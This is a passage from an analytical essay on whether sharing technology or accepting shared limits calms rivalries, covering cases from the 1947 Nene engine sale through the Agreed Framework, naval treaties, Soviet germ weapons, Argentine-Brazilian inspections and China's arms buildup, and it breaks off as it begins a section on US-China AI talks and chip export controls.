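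Britain gained little Soviet goodwill from the sale. It banned further exports of aircraft engines to the Soviet Union in March 1948, and the Soviet blockade of Berlin began three months later. The sale also angered the United States. Robert Lovett, the Under Secretary of State, told the British ambassador that another sale like it might affect other matters between their governments. In the early 1950s, American officials cited the Nene sale when they objected to Britain exporting its Comet airliner with newer engines. A government that arms its ally's enemy may lose some of the ally's trust, whether or not it gains any of the enemy's. Models of two rivals leave out this effect.

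### Trade under détente

American technology trade with the Soviet Union grew in the early 1970s as part of détente, the easing of relations that also produced the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger expected the Soviet Union to act with more restraint if it had more to lose from a quarrel. American companies also wanted Soviet orders.

The best-known project was a factory on the Kama River, designed to build 150,000 heavy trucks a year. Ford considered taking it on but dropped out in 1970 after Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected. The US government later licensed other American firms to supply equipment, including much of the foundry. In 1979 Lawrence Brady, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that engines from the plant were going into military vehicles. His superiors answered that the export licences had not forbidden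 this. That December, Soviet troops used Kama trucks in the invasion of Afghanistan, and the Carter administration then stopped exports to the plant.

Kama gave the Soviet army better transport, but hardly a new kind of weapon. The Soviet Union already made trucks, and western European firms were also equipping the factory, so an American refusal would mainly have delayed its construction and raised its cost. The more serious worry was that trade gave cover for acquiring technology with greater military value.

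Evidence of this came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. He photographed 4,000 KGB documents on collecting Western technology, and President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in the summer of 1981. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996) calls the Soviet effort substantial and successful. Only a few American officials had suspected it before Vetrov's documents arrived. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) dates the KGB's directorate for this work, and its collecting arm, Line X, to 1970, so the KGB was organising to take Western research before détente reached its height.

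Détente did make the work easier. SpyTalk reports that Soviet delegates, officially visiting as experts in subjects such as music or agriculture, often turned up at defence-related sites that were not on their itineraries. Weiss noticed this pattern before American intelligence had a source on any overall Soviet plan.

Most of the stolen technology helped the Soviets do sooner or better what they were already doing. According to Defense.info's *The Farewell Affair*, 66% of the benefits of the thefts were improvements to programmes already under way, and 27% were faster development of such programmes. An American government report, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East*, concluded that the West was "subsidizing the Soviet military buildup". That may be fair, but Vetrov's documents are much better evidence about theft than about licensed trade. A ban on truck equipment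 would not have stopped a spy from photographing a radar design, although fewer visiting delegations might have meant fewer spies.

Weiss thought the Soviets saw détente as a way to obtain grain, foreign credits and technology through better political relations. He quotes a Soviet statement that communists would have to go along with the capitalists for a while, keep up their military programmes, and return to a more aggressive policy by the mid-1980s. This fits the deterrence model, in which a rival takes the benefits and keeps pressing. The Soviet missile force kept improving through the 1970s, as did the American one. But Moscow also accepted the 1972 arms limits, so it may have wanted cheaper security as well as foreign machinery.

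Détente also did not show whether trade could lead to Soviet military restraint, because Washington never made trade depend on it. Instead, a law Congress passed in December 1974 required the Soviet Union to let its citizens emigrate freely if it wanted normal tariffs. Moscow rejected the terms the next month and abandoned the trade agreement it had signed in 1972. A government may refuse a condition about its treatment of its own citizens even if it would have accepted one about missiles.

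### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for defences that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. Soviet leaders feared that such a shield would help the United States strike first. A country that struck first would face only the few missiles its victim had left, and even an imperfect shield might stop those. Reagan answered that the United States would share the shield. In principle, sharing removes the danger, because each side could then stop the other's strike.

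Reagan made the offer in person to Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986. Under his plan, both countries would spend ten years eliminating their ballistic missiles while keeping to the treaty that restricted missile defences. After that, either could deploy defences, and America would share its own. He compared the shield to the gas masks that armies kept after agreeing not to use poison gas.

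According to the declassified American record of the meeting, Gorbachev said he could not take the idea seriously. He said the United States would not let the Soviet Union have oil-drilling equipment, automatic machine tools or even milking machines, and that sharing SDI would be "a second American revolution". Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought its benefits would not be shared.

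Reagan was probably sincere, but Gorbachev's doubts were reasonable. He judged a large promise about the future by the smaller decisions the same government was making at the time. The shield did not exist, and Reagan would leave office in January 1989, years before anyone could deploy it. He had no way to bind his successors or Congress. Many American officials disliked the idea, partly because an enemy that understood a defence in detail would know how to get past it. The offer also required nothing from the United States that year, so a president who had no intention of sharing could have made it just as easily.

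At Reykjavik, Reagan was asking for trust similar to what he had refused Gorbachev when they first met, at Geneva in 1985. Gorbachev had asked then, with some emotion, why Reagan would not believe that the Soviet Union would never attack. Reagan answered that no one could ask Americans to rely on personal faith instead of a sound defence.

The Soviets never received the technology, and the summit ended without agreement because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to the laboratory. Yet relations improved quickly. In early 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition for a deal on intermediate-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed a treaty on those missiles that December. The promise of technology seems to have contributed little to this. The talks themselves, which Gorbachev called a breakthrough, may have contributed more, because each leader learned how deeply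 the other was prepared to cut nuclear weapons.

### Reactors and oil for North Korea

By 1994 North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced enough plutonium for roughly one bomb a year. It had also unloaded about 8,000 used fuel rods, which held enough for perhaps five or six more, and two much larger reactors were under construction. The Clinton administration considered bombing the site. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea froze all of this work and let inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, the United States promised to organise the building of two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was running.

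The new reactors would also have produced plutonium, but they are harder to use secretly for bombs, and North Korea would have had to import their fuel. That would have given suppliers the kind of continuing leverage that Miller described in his work on nuclear power. The agreement also required North Korea to satisfy inspectors about all its past plutonium work before it could receive the reactors' key nuclear parts.

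The freeze held for eight years, and the fuel rods stayed in storage under inspection. Had the small reactor kept running, it could have produced enough plutonium for about eight bombs in that time. Halting the two larger reactors mattered most, because outside experts estimated that they could have supplied material for several dozen bombs a year once finished. Construction stopped for so long that North Korea never completed them.

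Meanwhile, North Korea was pursuing another route to a bomb. In the late 1990s it obtained centrifuges for enriching uranium from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The freeze covered only the plutonium sites, and inspectors at Yongbyon would not have seen a centrifuge workshop elsewhere. But the agreement also committed North Korea to carry out an earlier declaration with South Korea that ruled out enrichment, so the programme broke at least that promise.

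The Americans were late in keeping their promises. A few weeks after the signing, Clinton's Republican opponents won control of Congress, which was reluctant to pay for the oil, and shipments often fell behind schedule. South Korea and Japan, which were to pay for most of the reactors, took years to settle the finances. North Korea caused some of the delay by objecting to a South Korean reactor design and by landing a submarine crew in the South in 1996. Builders poured the first concrete for the reactors in August 2002, a few months before the target year for completion. Washington had also promised to move towards normal trade and diplomatic relations, but it did not lift most of its trade sanctions until 2000.

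In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, confronted officials in Pyongyang about enrichment. The Americans said the officials admitted to it, which North Korea later denied. The oil shipments stopped within weeks. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, extracted the plutonium from the stored rods, and tested a bomb in 2006.

The Americans say that North Korea cheated and that no government could go on supplying a country that was secretly seeking a bomb. The North Koreans say that the United States had never delivered what it promised and that in 2002 President Bush named their country as part of an "axis of evil". The order of events partly supports each side. North Korea was buying centrifuge technology before Bush took office, so his hostility cannot explain the decision. But by then the reactors were well behind schedule,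 and a government that doubted it would ever get them had a reason to keep another option. Nobody outside Pyongyang knows whether the enrichment programme began as insurance or as a plan to cheat.

Ending the agreement over North Korea's secret enrichment programme made things worse in the short run, because it removed the limits on its plutonium programme, and the plutonium was ready to use much sooner. American officials later became less certain how far enrichment had advanced by 2002. North Korea did not show outsiders a working enrichment plant until 2010, when Siegfried Hecker saw a hall that his hosts said held 2,000 centrifuges. However, continuing the oil shipments while ignoring the violation might have taught North Korea that it could cheat safely.

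### The AP1000 in China

In 2006 the American government endorsed a deal in which Westinghouse would sell China its new AP1000 power reactor and transfer the technology. Westinghouse had failed to find buyers elsewhere, and American reactor construction had almost stopped after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. China became the first country to build an AP1000. It now operates more of them than any other country, including the United States, and is building its own version, the CAP1000.

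Yanliang Pan, writing in *The Foreign Service Journal*, argues that the wider cooperation served both countries. His strongest evidence is the changes China made before the sale to qualify for American nuclear trade. It accepted some international inspection, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and stopped supplying nuclear technology to facilities that inspectors could not visit. After it emerged in 1996 that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan ring magnets, which are parts for centrifuges, Washington insisted on stricter Chinese export controls before American companies could do business, and American experts helped write the rules. China may have had other reasons to change, such as its standing abroad, but the order of events fits Pan's argument.

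His other argument is about safety. An accident in China could harm its neighbours and damage confidence in nuclear power everywhere. From the 1980s, Chinese specialists spent months or years training at the American nuclear regulator and national laboratories, and took American practices home. The Americans learned too, because China built its AP1000 reactors first. That experience helped the builders of the two in Georgia, though these still finished tens of billions of dollars over budget.

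In *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* (2019), Christopher Ford, then the Assistant Secretary of State responsible for nonproliferation, argued against sharing nuclear technology with China. He wrote that Beijing uses its nuclear industry to gain influence over countries that buy its reactors and to support its military. Chinese companies acquired foreign designs through both legal purchases and theft. In 2014, American prosecutors charged Chinese military hackers with stealing AP1000 reactor specifications and Westinghouse's negotiating plans while Westinghouse was doing business with a Chinese state firm. In 2016, they charged another state company, China General Nuclear, with conspiring to obtain American nuclear technology illegally.

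Ford worried more about diversion to military use than about theft. A supplier usually relies on the buyer's promise to keep technology in civilian use. In *Chinese Technology Transfer Challenges to U.S. Export Control Policy*, Ford (2018) argued that such promises mean very little in China, because its national policy of military-civil fusion aims to remove every barrier between civilian and military technology. He said Chinese institutions were already using Western civilian software to design reactors for ships, and that this work would benefit submarines and aircraft carriers. In October 2018 the United States sharply restricted civil nuclear exports to China, just as the first AP1000s were starting up there.

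Ford was defending a policy he had helped to make, but published Chinese research supports his claim about software. He had weaker evidence for how much the AP1000 itself has helped the navy. He described the naval reactors China had in service as decades behind NATO's, which suggests any benefit up to 2019 was limited. He also disputed the safety argument, saying China had expanded its industry faster than its regulators could manage. Pan's examples of training are not a direct answer to this, because China could train its regulators well and still have too few of them.

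Pan and Ford agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Pan accepts that theft and diversion were real problems and wants any new cooperation to focus on research with little military use. Ford conceded in 2018 that nuclear trade gives the United States much of its power to set safety and nonproliferation standards. He warned that a country outside the world nuclear market does not set the market's rules, and the American share of that market had fallen from 90% to 20% in thirty years.

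Refusing to sell China the AP1000 would probably not have stopped it from building modern reactors, because France and Russia were also selling to it and Chinese companies were developing their own designs. There is also no sign that the sale calmed the wider rivalry, since China's nuclear arsenal began its rapid growth while the reactors were being finished. China now uses one product of the cooperation, an export control system that American experts helped it set up, to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths, the metals that many electronics and weapons need.

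### Payment before delivery and promises after it

| Technology | What arrived | Condition | Military value | Could the recipient have managed without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engines | All 55 | None known | Direct | Yes, about two years later |
| Kama truck plant | Most of the equipment | None on weapons | Army transport | Yes, at greater cost |
| Missile defence | Nothing | Elimination of ballistic missiles | Direct | Unknown, since nobody had one |
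| North Korean reactors and oil | Oil, but no finished reactor | Plutonium freeze | Small while inspectors stayed | No, but it could make plutonium by itself |
| AP1000 | Reactors and designs | Nonproliferation steps first, civilian use afterwards | Possible help with naval reactors | Probably, with other suppliers |

In the two cases where recipients had to meet a specific condition on nuclear technology before they got what they wanted, they changed their behaviour. China tightened controls on its exports while it waited for American reactors, and North Korea stopped making plutonium while it waited for the reactors it was due. The changes went no further than the deals required. China's promises to stop helping other countries did not limit its own arsenal, and the North Korean freeze did not stop enrichment.

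A promise about how the technology will be used after delivery is much weaker, because the supplier can do little to enforce it except withhold the next delivery. Washington had some leverage over North Korea because it supplied fuel oil every year. Britain had no such leverage after selling the Nene, because the Soviets needed only a few engines to make thousands of their own. For the same reason, the bargain Stafford and Trager modelled releases technology in instalments.

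All five technologies had some military use, so calling a technology "dual-use" does not settle whether to share it. How directly and how soon it would help the rival's military matters more. The Soviets could use a fighter engine in war as soon as they had copied it, whereas a navy needs years of further work to learn much from a large power reactor.

The Soviets would eventually have got the technology without Britain, but that was a poor reason to sell it to them, because the two years they saved fell during a war. People often argue that a rival would get a technology anyway, as they now do about selling AI chips to China. If they are right, the seller also has less reason to expect anything in return, since a rival that can soon build something for itself will not give up much to get it early. North Korea, which could not have built large modern reactors, gave up more for the promise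 of them than the Soviet Union ever gave for engines or trucks.

These cases cannot show how often generosity works. Britain and Westinghouse wanted sales at least as much as they wanted a calmer rival, so continued rivalry is only weak evidence against sharing technology as a peace policy. The North Korean freeze comes closest to a real test, and it halted a weapons programme for eight years. Its weakness, like that of Reagan's offer at Reykjavik, was that the American promises had to be kept by people who had not made them. Congress delayed the oil, and a new president distrusted the agreement. A rival has more reason to believe an offer if the legislature has already approved the money, or if the first delivery arrives before the rival has to give up anything it cannot rebuild.

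## Bringing rivals into shared limits and rules

A government can agree to limit its weapons without giving its rival any technology to copy or study, but the rival may sign and then cheat, or may keep the agreement only while it is useful. The Soviet Union violated a ban on germ weapons, and Japan withdrew from limits on battleships. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants for more than thirty years. China joined most of the main arms control treaties in the 1980s and 1990s, but none of them caps the nuclear arsenal that it is now expanding.

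### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were each planning large new fleets of battleships. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. One of its stated aims, in the text printed as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), was to reduce "the burdens of competition in armament". The treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of 5:5:3 for the three largest navies.

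These caps were below existing levels, so most of the signatories scrapped many ships, according to a U.S. Navy history. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* puts the tonnage due for scrapping at over 1.6 million, nearly as much as the treaty allowed the five navies combined.

Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage but settled for 60%, which American codebreakers knew it would accept because they were reading Tokyo's telegrams. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, also saw a good reason to accept limits: the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet, which would then threaten Japan less. In an unlimited race against a much richer country, Japan would probably have ended up with well under 60%. The United States and Britain also promised not to strengthen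 most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made an attack on Japan harder.

No inspectors checked compliance with the limits, because each navy could count the others' battleships from outside. Tonnage was harder to verify, and several Japanese cruisers were much heavier than Tokyo declared.

Battleship building almost stopped, and the navies turned to what the treaty still allowed. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, navies became unwilling to build cruisers below that maximum, and a new competition began. The treaty capped aircraft carriers but let navies convert some unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into them. Naval Gazing (2018) lists two American conversions and two Japanese ones, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Both Japanese ships took part in the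 attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

In 1930 the three main naval powers met in London to close the gaps in the 1922 Washington treaty. According to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, Japan could now have 105,500 tons of destroyers, about 70% of the United States' 150,000, and the same tonnage of submarines as the United States. These terms were better than Japan's in 1922, but the cruiser limits infuriated many of its naval officers, who said that civilians had overruled the navy on national defence. That November a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted the treaty. Over the next few years the treaty's opponents pushed its supporters out of the navy's senior posts. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Less than a year later Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the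 treaty had allowed.

The treaty ended the naval race between Britain and the United States, which had few serious quarrels and came to see war with each other as merely theoretical. It postponed the race between Japan and the United States by about fifteen years. The delay saved all the governments a great deal of money, though it may also have led them to spend some of that money on carriers, which turned out to matter more than battleships.

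Japan left the treaty under leaders who wanted different things from those who had signed it. The Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, and leaders who wanted to act freely in China no longer thought a navy 60% the size of America's was enough. Japan's departure does not show that it had been using the treaty to get ahead, because once the limits were gone, the Americans began a building programme that Japan could not match, much as Katō had feared.

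### A ban without inspectors

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union had opposed a separate ban on such weapons but changed its position in 1971, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US Congress, notes that the Americans and Soviets removed a ban on research and a provision allowing on-site verification from an earlier British draft.

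At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. Ken Alibek, who helped to run it before he moved to the United States, says the Soviet Union built the largest and most advanced germ warfare establishment in the world over the next twenty years. In *Biohazard*, he writes that it stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. His memoir is one participant's account, and the quantities are hard to check. But President Boris Yeltsin confirmed to American officials that the secret programme had existed, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

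Outsiders had little chance of proving it earlier. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no other government had the right to inspect the site.

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent more than a decade on a history of the programme and interviewed several of its former leaders. They contend that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon at least partly because they wrongly believed that the United States was doing the same. Washington had encouraged this belief in the late 1960s with a covert campaign to make Moscow think the United States had a secret germ weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake", and the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports their view that it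 may have strengthened an existing suspicion. Nixon's 1969 decision was a large and genuine concession, but it did little to reassure Soviet officials because they could not see inside American laboratories and the same government had been feeding them false information about the work there.

The interviews may also be self-serving, since people who spent their careers breaking a treaty have a reason to say they thought the other side was breaking it too, and few Soviet records are open to check their accounts against. A paper from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, puts more weight on a small group of scientists and officials who kept the programme going, and who presumably had institutes and budgets to protect. The two explanations fit together quite well, because a secret programme needs a threat to justify it, and secrecy limits how many colleagues can question whether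 the threat is real. The programme was not a rogue operation, though, because the country's leaders approved its expansion while their diplomats were finishing the treaty.

Inspection would have made the cheating harder, and it might have removed one reason for it by letting Soviet experts check their suspicion that the United States had an offensive programme. Alibek visited former American weapons sites in December 1991 and later said the trip convinced him that the United States had none. But inspection would have been difficult, because a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security.

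### Argentina and Brazil open their secret plants

In the late 1970s, military governments ruled both Argentina and Brazil, and each had contingency plans for war with the other. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and both were secretly working on ways to enrich uranium and separate plutonium. They had also spent more than a decade arguing over Itaipu, a huge dam that Brazil was building with Paraguay just upstream of Argentina. Americas Quarterly (2015) quotes a September 1982 American intelligence estimate that if Argentina built a nuclear device, Brazil might move as fast as possible to get its own.

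The two governments settled the dispute over the dam in 1979. In May 1980, Brazil's president became the first Brazilian head of state to visit Argentina since 1935, and the two countries signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. Their nuclear officials had already begun working together, according to *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980*.

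In November 1983 Argentina announced that it had learned to enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a plant it had kept secret. It had told Brazil's president beforehand in a private letter. Brazil still stepped up its own enrichment work, but it did not panic. A Brazilian diplomat gave one reason at a conference of former officials from both countries, recorded in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015). A colleague at the embassy in Buenos Aires had studied the plant's electricity supply and concluded that it could not power enough compressors to enrich uranium on a significant scale.

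Within months Brazil informally suggested that both countries renounce nuclear explosions, including supposedly peaceful ones for engineering. Argentina agreed and proposed that they also inspect each other's plants, an idea that an American congressman, Paul Findley, had put to both governments in 1977. Brazil was not ready for mutual inspections. The Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* traces what happened next from government documents. In October 1985 a Brazilian air force plane left its route to fly over Pilcaniyeu twice. A month later Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, met his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney, and proposed mutual safeguards again, but Sarney's government would agree only to a working group. At the same meeting Alfonsín asked to visit the Itaipu dam, to show that the old quarrel was over.

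In August 1986 a Brazilian newspaper revealed deep shafts at an air force site in the Cachimbo hills, apparently dug for a nuclear test. Brazil told Argentina that the shafts were for storing nuclear waste. Alfonsín did not make a public issue of them and instead invited Sarney to see Pilcaniyeu, which Sarney visited in July 1987.

That September, before Brazil announced that it too could enrich uranium, Sarney sent an envoy, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín. Alfonsín toured Brazil's enrichment plant in April 1988, and in November Sarney saw the Argentine plant for separating plutonium. The head of Brazil's nuclear commission had advised against letting Alfonsín in because he feared, correctly, that one opening would lead to demands for more. In 1990 the two presidents' successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, agreed on a common system of accounting and inspection. In July 1991 their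 governments created an agency to run it, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. ABACC reports that it conducted 119 inspections in 2025 and had 75 facilities under its safeguards.

Ricupero's explanation of the timing suggests that a rival may be more willing to accept shared limits once it has caught up. He recalled that until Brazil could enrich uranium, it was very difficult to persuade its nuclear establishment to accept any freeze. Afterwards, he said, "it was as if we had tied the game". Argentina had proposed inspections while it was ahead, and Brazil had put them off, as the Soviet Union did with Baruch's plan. Even if the leading country considers an early offer generous, the country that is behind may see it as a trap, because a freeze at that point would lock in the gap.

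#### Were they racing for the bomb?

Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, describes two schools of thought. One holds that the two countries faced a real security dilemma and that each sought nuclear technology as insurance against the other. The other holds that neither greatly feared its rival. Mallea and colleagues support the second view after reading newly released documents and questioning the officials. They found that neither government was close to a weapon, and that both resented American efforts under President Carter to deny them technology more than they feared each other. On this view, the United States helped bring them together, mostly by causing this shared resentment.

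There is some evidence on the other side. Brazil's army minister reportedly spoke in favour of building a bomb in 1985, and the air force dug test shafts at Cachimbo, which suggests that someone in it wanted a nuclear device to test. A retired Argentine ambassador denied that his country had ever sought the bomb. A critic replied in *Argentina and the Bomb* (2000) that although no executive order for one had turned up, it "stretches credulity" to conclude from this that no programme existed. Mallea and colleagues also warn that former officials tended to describe the cooperation as smoother than the documents show. In 2012 the Argentines recalled little alarm about the Cachimbo shafts, but at a similar meeting in 1996 nobody had challenged the claim that the shafts caused serious concern.

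Both countries probably wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, and a few Brazilian officers wanted to build one. But neither country was arming mainly in response to the other, so this was at most the beginning of an arms race. The case is fairly good evidence that openness can keep a rivalry from becoming an arms race, but much weaker evidence that it can stop one already under way.

Civilian rule mattered more for the later steps than for the early ones. Generals settled the dam dispute, signed the 1980 agreement and sent the letter of 1983. Civilian presidents opened the secret plants, and they had domestic reasons to do so, since an agreement with the neighbour also helped each of them against rivals at home. Alfonsín took office in December 1983, after defeat in the Falklands War had discredited the Argentine military, and he wanted to keep the officers under control and avoid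 an expensive competition. Sarney had become president only because the man chosen for the post died before taking office, and he used the visits to assert his authority over a programme that the armed forces largely ran. Collor went further, sealing one of the Cachimbo shafts in September 1990, and the man he appointed to head the nuclear commission helped dismantle the secret programme.

### China joins the rules

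In the 1970s China was party to almost no arms control agreements. It then joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and the NPT in 1992, signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Two books give different accounts of why it did so and what membership changed.

In *Social States* (2008), Alastair Iain Johnston looked for changes in state conduct that rewards and threats could not explain. He described three ways that taking part in an institution might cause such changes. Newcomers who are unsure how to behave copy other members. Members also care about their standing in the group, so praise and disapproval can influence them even when nobody offers a reward. Finally, some officials may come to believe the arguments they hear.

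He found signs of all three in China. After it joined the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1980, it sent specialists, wrote working papers as other delegations did, and gradually built up a group of arms control experts at home. His main evidence on standing is the test ban. China signed it without being paid to, even though it had conducted far fewer nuclear tests than the United States and a ban would therefore hurt its weapons designers more. Johnston argued that its leaders did not want other countries, especially developing ones, to see China as the obstacle to a popular treaty. His evidence on persuasion comes from the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue among Asian and Pacific governments that began in 1994. Chinese officials at first suspected that others would use the forum against them. Within a few years, the officials who handled it were arguing inside their own government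 for this kind of dialogue.

The test ban is a less clear case than it looks, because China gave up less by signing than its count of tests suggests. It signed less than two months after ending its 1990s test programme, which had given it much of what it needed. According to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), that programme helped to develop the warhead now on one of China's main families of long-range missiles. Johnston's evidence on persuasion also comes largely from interviews with diplomats, who would naturally speak well of the meetings they attended. His account is still plausible for those diplomats, but it is less clear how far their views spread.

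Concern for standing can also turn a country against an agreement. Japanese naval officers treated the 60% ratio as a mark of inferiority, and defending membership of the naval treaties became a political liability.

Evan Medeiros, in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), studied China's exports of nuclear and missile technology and gave much more weight to Washington's role. The United States imposed sanctions on Chinese firms and offered access to American nuclear technology and permission to launch American satellites. Chinese promises often followed this bargaining. In 1997, for instance, China agreed to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran as Washington prepared to open up civilian nuclear trade. Progress on missiles was slower, partly because Chinese officials tied the issue to American arms sales to Taiwan. Medeiros thought that Chinese officials also came to accept the case against spreading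 nuclear weapons, more readily than the case against selling missiles.

The two books mostly cover different actions by China, so both can be right. China may have signed a treaty that most of the world wanted because it cared about its standing, but trade and sanctions better explain why it stopped sales that earned its companies money.

#### The build-up of the 2020s

In the mid-2000s the Federation of American Scientists estimated that China had about 200 nuclear warheads, and in 2020 the Pentagon still put the number in the low 200s. Kristensen and colleagues now estimate about 620. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, give the same figure for January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. They also think China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, although it stores most of its warheads separately.

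These estimates share authors, so they do not confirm each other. They are also less certain than they appear. Kristensen and colleagues can reach a total above 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's new missile silos. Without those warheads, the forces they can observe would account for roughly 460.

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To get there, China would have to add about 380 in some four years, or 95 a year. It added an estimated 20 in 2025. Kristensen and colleagues consider the projection feasible but say it seems simply to assume that the growth rate of 2019 to 2023 will continue. American forecasts have been badly wrong before. The Defense Intelligence Agency predicted in 1984 that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it would have more than 460 by 2020.

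China says it "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race", according to The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World*. China also declined an American proposal for three-way talks with Russia because its arsenal was much smaller, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This resembles Brazil's position before 1987. A country that is far behind sees little reason to discuss limits until it has partly caught up.

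None of the treaties China joined limits how many warheads it can have, so the build-up is not a simple case of cheating. But it is evidence against the idea that taking part in arms control gradually makes a government more restrained in general. The party leadership and the armed forces decide how many missiles China builds, and they spent far less time at arms control talks in Geneva than the diplomats Johnston studied. If they had picked up the habits of arms control, one would expect China to be at least more open. China did hold arms control consultations with the United States in November 2023, and it warned several governments before a long-range missile test in September 2024. But it has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017.

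Medeiros's account fits the evidence better because it predicts Chinese restraint only where Washington had something to trade, and Washington made no offer in exchange for limits on the size of China's arsenal. This is not very encouraging for anyone who wants to repeat the method. Access to reactors and satellite launches was enough to get China to adopt export controls, but China would probably want limits on American forces in return for limits on its own.

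### When shared limits last

The table sets the four cases side by side.

| Case | Could each side check? | What the rival wanted | What happened to the build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Yes, by counting ships | Japan wanted a smaller American fleet, and later a free hand in China | It stopped until 1936, but cruisers multiplied |
| Germ weapons | No | The Soviet Union wanted the weapons | It grew after the signing |
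| Argentina and Brazil | Very little until 1987, then more each year | Both wanted less outside pressure and lower costs | Neither built a bomb |
| China's treaties | Partly | China wanted standing and trade | No treaty limited it, and it sped up around 2020 |

The limits that held did so while the people who controlled the weapons preferred the limit to what they could gain without it, and while each side could see enough to know that the other was complying. The limits on battleships met both conditions until different men took charge of the Japanese navy. The ban on germ weapons met neither, because the Soviet leadership wanted the weapons and nobody could inspect for them.

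The test ban fits this pattern, although it has never formally entered into force. It has held where a violation would be obvious, and the current dispute is about an alleged explosion small enough to be hard to detect. An international sensor network can detect all but very small nuclear explosions, and nobody claims that China has conducted a large one since 1996. In February 2026, an American official accused China of conducting a test on 22 June 2020 that produced a nuclear yield. China called the accusation groundless.

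Argentina and Brazil fit the pattern worst, even though they are the clearest success. Neither had any right to inspect the other until the 1990s, and both ran secret nuclear plants for most of the 1980s. Brazil also had what looked like a test site. Spektor notes that Argentina knew about the site, although Brazil had never officially disclosed it. If restraint depends on being able to check on a rival, the two countries should have entered an arms race in those years.

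Part of the answer is that Argentina and Brazil had other ways of judging each other. Their scientists met often, and embassy staff could estimate a plant's capacity from its electricity supply. But this could not have ruled out a small hidden programme, and the shafts at Cachimbo suggested that Brazil had one. The better explanation is that neither government wanted a bomb badly enough to treat its neighbour's secrets as a reason to build one, and that they accepted inspection because they were already willing to hold back.

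The inspections still seem to have made an existing restraint easier to keep as governments changed. In 1989 foreign observers feared that Menem and Collor would undo what Alfonsín and Sarney had begun, because both new presidents came from the opposition. Instead they created ABACC, and its inspectors have kept working under later presidents who openly disliked each other. Inspections would not have helped the naval treaties in this way, because Japan's new leaders left openly, with two years' notice.

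## AI talks and chip controls between the United States and China

The United States and China have agreed to discuss the dangers of AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in major military decisions. They have not limited how fast either develops the technology. Meanwhile, Washington uses export controls, which limit selling or sharing listed goods and knowledge abroad, to keep the best chips from Chinese companies. Its latest controls took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised to cooperate more on AI.

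### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI could cause catastrophic harm | Any limit or check |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing in public | Whether to meet again |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans decide on nuclear use | How either could check |
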